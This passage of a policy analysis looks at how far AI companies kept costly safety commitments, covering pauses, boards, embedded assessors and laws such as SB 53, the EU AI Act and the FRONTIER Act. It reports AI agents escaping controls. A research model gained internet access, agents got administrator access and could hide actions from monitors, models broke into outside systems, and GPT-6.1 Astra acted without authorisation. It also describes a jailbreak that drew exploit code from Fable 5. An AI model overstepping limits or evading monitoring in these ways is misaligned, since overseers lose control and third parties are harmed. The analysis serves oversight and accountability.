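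If developers need each model to help build the next, a 90-day wait allows at most four generations a year and a 60-day wait allows six, no matter how fast AI systems do the rest of the work. The wait would therefore have little effect on a company that takes a year to build each model, but a large effect on one that takes a month. It doesn't limit how much more capable each generation can be.

Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait voluntarily, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). On its own, this would allow up to 26 generations a year, so it is much weaker than the proposed law. But it could show which research has to stop during the wait and whether staff can get round the rule, the kind of information Karnofsky hoped a testbed would provide.

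In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, propose limits on how capable superintelligence can become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human capabilities improve. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. This is an if-then commitment, which Altman and Brockman would apply to the whole industry so that more cautious companies aren't at a competitive disadvantage.

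InfoCom points out that the proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the limits or what role governments would have. Altman himself called it "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, in a post quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*.

Measuring capability would also be difficult. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Roughly, a model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and better models score lower. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that laboratories can't easily compare their figures, and that perplexity misses improvements from letting a model reason step by step. A company could therefore make a model much more capable without appearing to approach the limit. Outsiders can't check the figures OpenAI has published, because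 they come from its internal code.

### Whether the rules suit the companies

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's plan has met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. An opinion piece, Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), repeats the complaint about the evaluators' ties to the company. Amodei published the plan less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut. The shares were about 8% higher that day, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026), even though Anthropic had announced a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model. AI shares had been fluctuating, so the rise is weak evidence of whether investors thought the rules would help the company.

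The provisions are better evidence than the timing. A company that only wanted protection would probably ask for immunity from lawsuits if it followed the new rules, but under Amodei's plan developers would remain liable for the harm they cause. Such a company would probably also want federal law to displace stricter state laws. In June, Amodei did want this for the specific safety functions that a federal law would cover, but by November he wanted states to be free to go further. The framework Anthropic (2026) published in June also exempts start-ups through revenue and spending thresholds.

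Other provisions would benefit Anthropic. A law requiring embedded evaluators would, as critics say, raise costs for Anthropic's rivals, and the export controls Amodei wants would hold back Chinese competitors. OpenAI could easily accept its own proposal until someone decides who sets the limits and how to measure capability. Legislators should take the companies' technical knowledge seriously but should not let the companies choose the auditors, thresholds or penalties.

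They should also consider what the companies leave out. Karnofsky thinks that, in the current political climate, governments will find it much easier to require what developers already do. Measures that every company finds too expensive may then never reach the legislature, even if they would reduce the risk most. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), AI safety experts argue that Amodei's plan would not stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Amodei opposes even a pause, so supporters of a ban can't wait for a company to try one first.

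## Whether AI companies keep safety commitments that cost them something

If companies volunteer only for measures they can easily bear, the value of corporate governance depends heavily on what they do when a promise becomes hard to keep. Publishing a safety framework takes some staff time, filtering dangerous requests takes a team of engineers, and stopping work on a new model for a year could lose a company its place among the leading developers. A good record on easy promises is therefore weak evidence that a company will keep hard ones, and most of the scores that outsiders have given AI companies combine both kinds.

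### What the audits measure

Beginning in 2023, leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, which included testing models before release and protecting unreleased model weights from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored the 16 companies on their public disclosures, using a detailed rubric. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. The average for protecting weights was 17%, with 11 companies scoring zero.

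Good security is one of the more expensive items on the list, so this result fits the idea that companies neglect costly promises. But the audit was based only on what companies had made public. A company that had spent heavily on security but did not disclose it, perhaps to avoid helping thieves, would score zero, as would one that had done nothing.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Campos and colleagues at SaferAI, examines how much companies promise in the first place. It scores 12 safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the highest score on each criterion would get 54%, so most could promise much more by adopting commitments their peers have already made.

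The gap was widest in risk governance, where a company that copied its best peers would score 75% but the median score was 20%. Giving a senior executive responsibility for risk costs very little money, yet the median score for this was zero, and only Anthropic described such a role in detail. Seven of the 12 companies also scored zero on internal audit. The main drawback of these measures for companies is a loss of control, because a risk officer might object to a launch. Most companies also kept their discretion over pausing development, the most expensive step, by using phrases such as "may consider".

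Campos and his colleagues scored what companies wrote in their frameworks, and a company might do more or less than its framework says. They checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and the scoring involved judgement. Their criteria follow a risk management framework that Campos had proposed with others, so a low score partly reflects disagreement with him about what a framework should contain. A company can also keep all its commitments by making very few. Some companies weakened their commitments when they revised their frameworks and didn't clearly explain why.

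The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (July 2025) graded seven companies on their conduct as well as their policies. None scored above a D for existential safety planning, although companies were claiming they would build AGI within the decade. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. The index predates the events that provide most of the evidence on costly commitments.

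OpenAI pledged at least 20% of its computing resources to safety. Jan Leike, a safety researcher who had left the company, said it hadn't kept the pledge. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reaffirmed the pledge in 2024, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without seeing how OpenAI divides its computing power and what it counts as safety work.

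### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has included some moderately expensive promises and one that could have been ruinous. The original version, published in September 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with stricter levels for more capable models. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research institute GovAI, that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the next level's safeguards in place in time.

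Anthropic kept the moderately expensive promise when it activated ASL-3 in May 2025, a set of safeguards aimed mainly at people with modest resources who want help making chemical or biological weapons. Announcing the third version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) says the policy led it to develop more accurate classifiers, which screen users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. This agrees with Karnofsky's account of why Anthropic's models became much harder to jailbreak, or trick into ignoring their safeguards. The company says the cost was reasonable.

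Both accounts come from people with a stake in the policy, and nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done without it. Some other companies have since introduced similar classifiers. They may have been following Anthropic's example, as Anthropic suggests, or any developer might have built classifiers once its models became capable enough in biology. Still, this case is the best evidence that a written commitment can get a company to do expensive work.

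Anthropic let a smaller promise lapse at the same time. In 2023 it had committed to defining ASL-4, including tests that would warn when a model was approaching that level, before it trained ASL-3 models. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections without having published those tests. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and cited an October 2024 revision. Anthropic later added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Writing the tests would have cost far less than a pause, but the tests might have triggered expensive safeguards later.

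Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published on 24 February 2026, removed the language implying that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections, but it now only recommends that the industry protect model weights from state-level adversaries. The old policy would have required Anthropic to do this for more capable models. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic will adopt stronger safeguards only if other companies do too or if it has a clear lead.

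Anthropic also changed the threshold for AI systems that do AI research. The next threshold had been a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. If a model reached it, the company would have had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. The threshold is now a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Anthropic no longer commits to writing the case, though it recommends that the industry make a "strong argument". This weakens the policy where loss of control is the main concern, since a model could do a great deal of research before it doubled the rate of progress.

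Anthropic's pause commitment, as written in 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. A later version let it lower its safeguards if any competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. The condition for an exception had therefore become much easier to meet before Anthropic dropped the commitment.

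In exchange, Anthropic promised to be more open. Every three to six months, it will publish a Risk Report in which it assesses the overall danger and explains why it is going ahead. The reports also cover models used only internally that Anthropic thinks pose significantly more risk than its public ones. Anthropic will also publicly grade its progress on the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. One goal is to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or other AI systems. The company says these goals are not hard commitments.

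External review of Anthropic is limited. An independent reviewer has to examine a Risk Report only if the model is "highly capable" and the public version of the report is heavily redacted. Williams and Freund call the capability condition a very high bar. Anthropic's models didn't meet it in February, although the company was already piloting external reviews. A third party also checks each year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures. Otherwise, the company sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

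Like Karnofsky, Anthropic cited the race with less careful companies and the ambiguity of its test results, and it added that governments had moved slowly. A single company might be unable to meet the requirements at the highest levels. RAND describes its strictest standard for protecting model weights, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

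Williams and Freund agree with the critics that Anthropic failed to correct the impression that its pause commitment was binding. Their first reaction was rather negative, but they came to think admitting the constraints was better than leaving in place a promise Anthropic wouldn't keep. They had already doubted that it would ever pause. They also suggest commitments Anthropic could have made on its own without giving up much, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval before deploying models above a certain capability.

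Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment before it came due. It never admitted to crossing a threshold that required a pause and carrying on anyway, so whether it broke a promise depends partly on what counts as breaking one. But the withdrawal removed the protection the commitment offered, so anyone planning around it should treat the withdrawal as a failure of the commitment, even if they think Anthropic was right to withdraw it.

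### Pauses and delays in 2026

Later in 2026, after AI agents at several companies had got past their controls, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped or delayed valuable work.

| Step | Trigger | Length | Who else could have required it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses part of its training (August) | Attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks | Nobody |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models (September) | A research model gains limited internet access | 11 days | Nobody |
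| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Unauthorised behaviour by the model | Open-ended | The safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit |
| Anthropic pauses riskier training environments (summer) | Break-ins by its models during tests | Several weeks | Nobody |
| Anthropic delays training its next model (November) | No incident, according to the company | At least six weeks | Nobody |

OpenAI had already taken a smaller step in July. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after seeing new kinds of failure that its tests had missed. In August, according to Axios, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models it was preparing to release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI also kept its largest planned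 training run on hold until 28 August.

The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the September pause covered all training of the company's most capable models and ended on 1 October, after 11 days. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and it fixed the weaknesses they found. The company itself then decided that it was safe to resume.

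Outsiders have only partly checked OpenAI's defences. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes a separate pilot review by the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research. The reviewers found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes by 22 October.

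OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over concerns that its own researchers had voiced, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Shelving the model may have cost more than the training pauses, since a finished model can earn money, but OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra to sell, and a model that takes unauthorised actions is a bad product. The training pauses also protected the company, because agents had gained administrator access to its internal systems, according to Not For Private Gain. It's hard to tell how much of this restraint was for the public's benefit, since OpenAI had good reasons of its own to fix the problem.

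Anthropic announced its first pause on 31 August. For several weeks it had stopped using some higher-risk training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks. The pause followed the discovery that its own models had broken into other organisations' systems, so the same doubt applies.

The delay Anthropic announced on 30 November is better evidence. The company moved the start of training for its next model from November to January to improve the model's alignment and the protection of its weights. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei denied that any safety or security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision. Anthropic had already transferred dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. It had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal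 systems. So nine months after giving up its firm commitment to security that could withstand attacks by states, the company was making substantial sacrifices to improve its security anyway.

It is hard to say how much the delay sets Anthropic back. Amodei says the leading US companies are often only a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of a rival, a six-week delay would use up nearly half of its lead. But smaller research projects are continuing, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*, and the company had released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November. It also postponed the general release of some other advanced models that didn't meet its standards, and limited internal use of one. Amodei says he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied by January, so Anthropic will judge for itself whether it has met its own standard.

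The old Responsible Scaling Policy could have required a much longer delay than any of these steps involved. Based on Karnofsky's account, a pause until Anthropic could protect its weights from state-backed thieves might have lasted a year or more, compared with six weeks and 11 days here. The record of 2026 therefore supports the claim that leading companies will accept delays of weeks, especially after an embarrassing incident, but none is known to have accepted a delay long enough to lose its position.

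In September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and he cited Meta's own decision to delay its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. He has a point if a few weeks of extra work are enough to make each new model safe. But if a future model needs a year of work, Meta's delay is no reason to think a company would wait that long while its competitors carried on.

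No outside body could have required OpenAI or Anthropic to stop training, or prevented them from resuming too soon. The accord that both companies signed with the White House in September is voluntary. The closest thing to an exception is that the safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit had the power to block the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Boards and trusts

That committee is part of a structure that had already failed once. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit had undisputed legal power over the company and no duty to maximise investors' returns. It dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Within five days the company agreed to reinstate him, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him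 left the board.

The episode is an imperfect test of a safety commitment because the directors didn't say they had dismissed Altman over a particular safety decision. But it showed that the directors' legal power may not be enough, because the company can't function if its staff leave with the chief executive. Many employees also held shares whose value depended on the company's success. Here they used their leverage, which people often count as a force for safety, against the only body with formal authority to overrule management.

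Anthropic designed its Long-Term Benefit Trust to be harder to override. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* reported in 2023 that the founders were handing control of the company's board to a group of experts who would gain only limited financial benefit from its success. The idea is that the people who choose the directors will be more willing to back a costly decision if they have little to gain financially from the company's success.

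Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy gives the trust a more specific job. The board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report if Anthropic relies on the argument that releasing a model adds little marginal risk, meaning extra danger on top of what already exists. For example, Anthropic might argue this about a model that could help someone make a pathogen if a rival's model already offers the same help. This check is sensible because every company in a race can make the same argument and the total risk still rises.

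Trustees can still come under pressure. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The company has since gone public, raising $81 billion on 19 November 2026 in what KTVU calls the largest initial public offering on record. No public dispute has yet tested whether the trustees would resist pressure better than OpenAI's board did.

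### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Outside evaluators with enough access could at least tell the public whether a company is keeping its promises. In September, Altman pledged to give them "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations that study the safety or inner workings of AI models.

| Assessor | What it will examine | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
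| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI selects the employees it can talk to |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers a single run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | No published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

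Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI as assessors for four months. They can query unfinished versions of models and examine training data, including records of the models' reasoning, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Outsiders normally don't have this access. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical feasibility, but not simply because it is unfavourable.

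Transluce negotiated similar protections for its six-week pilot with OpenAI, which begins in early December. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and will report publicly which requests for access OpenAI refused. It can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, but the safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit will receive its full findings. Internal models matter most for loss of control, so on that risk the public has to rely on a committee that reports to OpenAI's own nonprofit.

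None of this amounts to the access Altman promised. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objecting that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This requirement would give an employee who thinks the company is hiding a problem good reason to keep quiet.

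The risk to such an employee is real. According to Zvi, OpenAI had recently fired three people who worked on safety, ostensibly for inappropriately sharing information during an outside collaboration. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Korbak isn't a neutral witness, since OpenAI had just fired him, but the published terms support him on the question of access.

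OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. That may happen, since Transluce and OpenAI both intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027. The assessors can also ask to speak to more employees, but OpenAI will decide how much more access to give.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR shows that broader access is feasible. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in October Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and internal tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams. METR can publish its assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval, subject to limited redactions for matters such as customer data. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is for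 evaluators to understand its systems as well as the company does. At OpenAI, METR will study one training run, within agreed limits on access.

Outside investigators need time as well as access. When METR and another organisation investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, their three researchers had only six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) The researchers had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers. A four-month visit is a large improvement, but it is still temporary.

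*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from an audit of a particular system over a limited period to continuous verification that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. OpenAI's pilots appear near the bottom of this scale because they are short and OpenAI controls much of the evidence. METR's position at Anthropic looks stronger, but Anthropic granted the access voluntarily and no statute prevents it from withdrawing it.

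The four pilots are also mostly about how OpenAI's models behave. Zvi points out that none of them will check whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments.

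## What national and state measures have required and changed so far

None of OpenAI's outside assessors will check whether the company follows its own safety rules, but state laws are starting to address this. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and from 2028 Illinois will require them to hire an outside auditor. Other measures range from tests that companies can decline to an order that took two models off the market. The table places these measures on the five levels of national measure: refrain from harm (1), gather information (2), require disclosure (3), require independent verification (4), and hold the power to stop training or release (5).

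| Measure | Level | Position in December 2026 | Clearest change in conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 2 | Tests models with developers' consent | Officials attacked Fable 5's safeguards before launch |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Signed 29 September 2026 | Too early to tell |
| California's SB 53 | 3 | In force since January 2026 | Frameworks have legal force |
| New York's RAISE Act | 3 | Takes effect in January 2027 | None yet |
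| Illinois's SB 315 | 4 | Audits begin in 2028 | No audits yet |
| EU AI Act | 3 and 5 | Commission can enforce since 2 August 2026 | Most leading developers signed a code of practice |
| US directive on Fable 5 | 5 | Lifted after 18 days | Two models offline, then a new safeguard |
| US chip export controls | 5, over hardware | In force, with many licences | Chinese buyers need approval |
| FRONTIER Act | 3, 4 and 5 | Bill in the House | None |

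### Testing that companies agree to

Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities and looks for ways around their safeguards, but it has no legal power to demand access to a model. Its work on Fable 5 before the June 2026 launch was part of thousands of hours of testing by governments, private organisations and the developer, Anthropic. Anthropic says that no tester found a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities at once. The tests gave two governments first-hand knowledge of the model but gave the institute no say in whether it was launched.

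The American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also relies heavily on cooperation. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on AI security. According to a report Mitchell quotes in *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*, the order asks some companies to give the government 30 days to review frontier models before release. Anthropic released Fable 5 a week later, but it had been working with officials well before the order, so the timing doesn't show that it cut the review short. Still, a company can decline a requested wait, and the developers whose models most need checking may be the least willing to cooperate.

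The accord that OpenAI and Anthropic signed with the White House on 29 September is also voluntary, so a company that ignores it breaks no law. Both companies had promised earlier that month to give outside evaluators access, so it will be hard to tell whether the accord caused any later improvement.

### Disclosure and audit laws

Besides a framework, SB 53 requires large developers to publish a report on each new frontier model and to tell the state's emergency services office about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. That is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the law's $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for the leading developers.

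A company that expected to earn an extra $100 million by launching a model a month early would have to commit more than 100 separate violations before the fines outweighed the gain, even if it were certain to be caught. The law therefore has to rely mainly on embarrassment and managers' reluctance to break it.

It's hard to point to anything a company has done differently because of SB 53. At least twelve developers had published frameworks before the law took effect. Developers can no longer ignore these documents without legal risk, but they can still rewrite them. For example, Anthropic removed an implied promise to pause from its framework less than eight weeks after the law took effect. It published the new version and explained the change, and SB 53 doesn't require companies to promise a pause.

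Any fines California has issued under SB 53 have attracted little attention. The state's best-known action against a frontier developer, Rob Bonta's suit against OpenAI, relies on older laws.

The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. California, like Illinois, counts loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and counts a model's deception of its developer only under strict conditions. The definition could exclude many of the more than 80 incidents in Bonta's complaint, even though they are the best warnings so far of how a loss of control might happen.

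New York's RAISE Act will shorten the incident-reporting deadline to 72 hours and allow fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by adding auditors. If an auditor finds that a company skipped a test required by its framework, the auditor will have evidence that the company broke the law. But under many frameworks a company only "may consider" a pause, so an auditor can't fault it for considering one and deciding against it.

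California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have had the state designate private bodies to certify AI developers. Certified developers would have gained a defence in some lawsuits over harm caused by their models. Certification would have been optional, so a developer that wasn't worried about lawsuits could have chosen not to get certified.

Utah came close to passing a law much like California's. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that HB 286 would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and would have given whistleblowers a right to sue. It passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House objected. Its Republican author, Doug Fiefia, has since won a Senate seat and plans to reintroduce the bill, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal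 Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

The European Union's AI Act goes further than any of the state laws. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must then test the model, including by attacking it, and assess and reduce its systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

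The penalties are also much larger. For a company with worldwide turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine of 3% would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for a single violation.

The Act's most visible effect so far came before the Commission could fine anyone, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code of practice that developers can use to show they are complying. Meta refused to sign. Signing suggests that the companies take the law seriously, but it doesn't prove that any of them trained or guarded a model differently. No fine or recall of a frontier model is widely known, but by December the Commission had held these powers for only four months, which is little time to build a case.

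### Why the US government suspended Fable 5

The American directive of June 2026 changed a company's conduct far more visibly than any of these laws. On 9 June, Anthropic had released two versions of the same underlying model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity, while Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, was released to the public.

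Researchers at Amazon then found a way round Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. After learning of their report, the government issued its directive on 12 June, three days after the launch. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented and says a US official confirmed that it came from the Commerce Department. Bove explains that the administration feared hostile actors could bypass the safeguards and misuse the models.

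Anthropic disputes that the technique gave attackers anything new. It says that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. If so, suspending Fable removed very little danger, because an attacker could have used another model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it says the government's letter gave no specific details to weigh against it. The company also says that CAISI's researchers later tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

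On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding.

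The directive succeeded in stopping a release. Anthropic complied at once, although it thought the order was a mistake. But the government had no published standard for deciding when a jailbreak is serious enough to justify such an order. Anthropic argues that if officials applied the same standard to every company, new releases would essentially stop. Some people would welcome that, but it would be strange to adopt such a policy this way.

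With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Its proposal has four criteria:

1. How much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do.
2. How many different kinds of attack it makes possible.
3. How easily someone can turn it into a real attack.
4. How easily someone can discover it.

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first criterion. With a shared scale, officials and companies would at least have to say which criterion they disagree about. But developers would benefit from a scale that made their own flaws look minor, so governments shouldn't let them write it alone.

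Export controls were also a poor tool for this purpose because they separate people by nationality. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that Anthropic disabled the models for everyone only because it could not reliably verify nationality in real time, and that the directive did not order a general shutdown. With such checks, an American criminal could have kept using Fable while a foreign engineer defending a hospital's network lost access.

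The longest-lasting effect may be on how much the government learns. Anthropic promised to give officials early access to its frontier models, let them test the safeguards, tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Companies are more likely to agree to such requests if they know the government can take a model off the market. But Anthropic's promises don't bind its rivals, and the company wants strong regulation that applies the same rules to all frontier developers.

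### The FRONTIER Act

The federal FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would give the government a clearer power to stop a model by letting the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). An order could cover the model's development and internal use as well as its release.

Under the bill, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary renewed it based on a new finding. Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The company could seek an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. The penalty for breaking an order could reach $10 million per violation per day, and a wilful violation would be a crime.

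This would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The June directive probably would not have qualified. The bill sets the same thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage as the state laws, and it counts help with a cyber weapon only if that help isn't publicly available. If several other models could give the same help, the case for restricting Fable would have been weak. But officials might still have been able to use export controls by citing a different national security concern.

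The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. Read literally, the definition requires the chance to exist now, but the disaster could be years away. A court might read the clause more strictly.

Other duties would depend on the developer's size, as the next table shows. Developers in each tier would also have to meet the requirements of the tiers below.

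| Tier | Which companies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a framework; have an annual compliance audit; report catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
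| Very large | Over the same period, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier to assess whether its safeguards are adequate |

The bill would count loss of control as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt, so it would probably cover many of the cases that the state laws miss. Breaking the transparency or verification rules could cost up to $1 million per violation per day. A single violation lasting a year could therefore bring fines of up to $365 million, which would be significant even for a very large developer.

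A verifier would have to judge whether the developer's framework was good enough, whereas a compliance auditor would check only whether the developer had followed it. The verifier could see unredacted records at any time and would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk. It could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to fall short, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

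The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill, argues that this arrangement would draw on private specialists' expertise and greater capacity and leave the Commerce Department to set the licensing criteria. But developers would still choose their own verifiers, and Keith said Utah legislators are trying to work out how to prevent the resulting conflicts of interest. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, said at the same event that lawmakers first need to decide what an AI audit would measure.

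Under the FRONTIER Act, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test could permit a lot of danger. Suppose a model would bring $60 billion in benefits but had a 1% chance of causing a disaster costing $5 trillion. The expected harm would be $50 billion, so the model would pass. Many people would reject a 1% chance of such a disaster from a single product, especially if they received few of its benefits.

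*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* also faults the Act for letting officials raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to reach a given capability. If a model that takes 3 × 10^26 operations to train today took a tenth as many in a few years, a company could train an equally dangerous one without being covered by the law.

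Employees might also lose protection. The June discussion draft of the bill included whistleblower protections, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but Trahan's summary of the bill introduced in July lists no such section. These protections matter because employees may be the first to see that a company is ignoring its framework.

Section 9(b), the preemption clause, has caused the most argument. The June draft proposed preempting state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July version would stop states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office said it was aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. States could still enforce generally applicable laws, so the bill would probably have allowed Bonta's suit against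 OpenAI.

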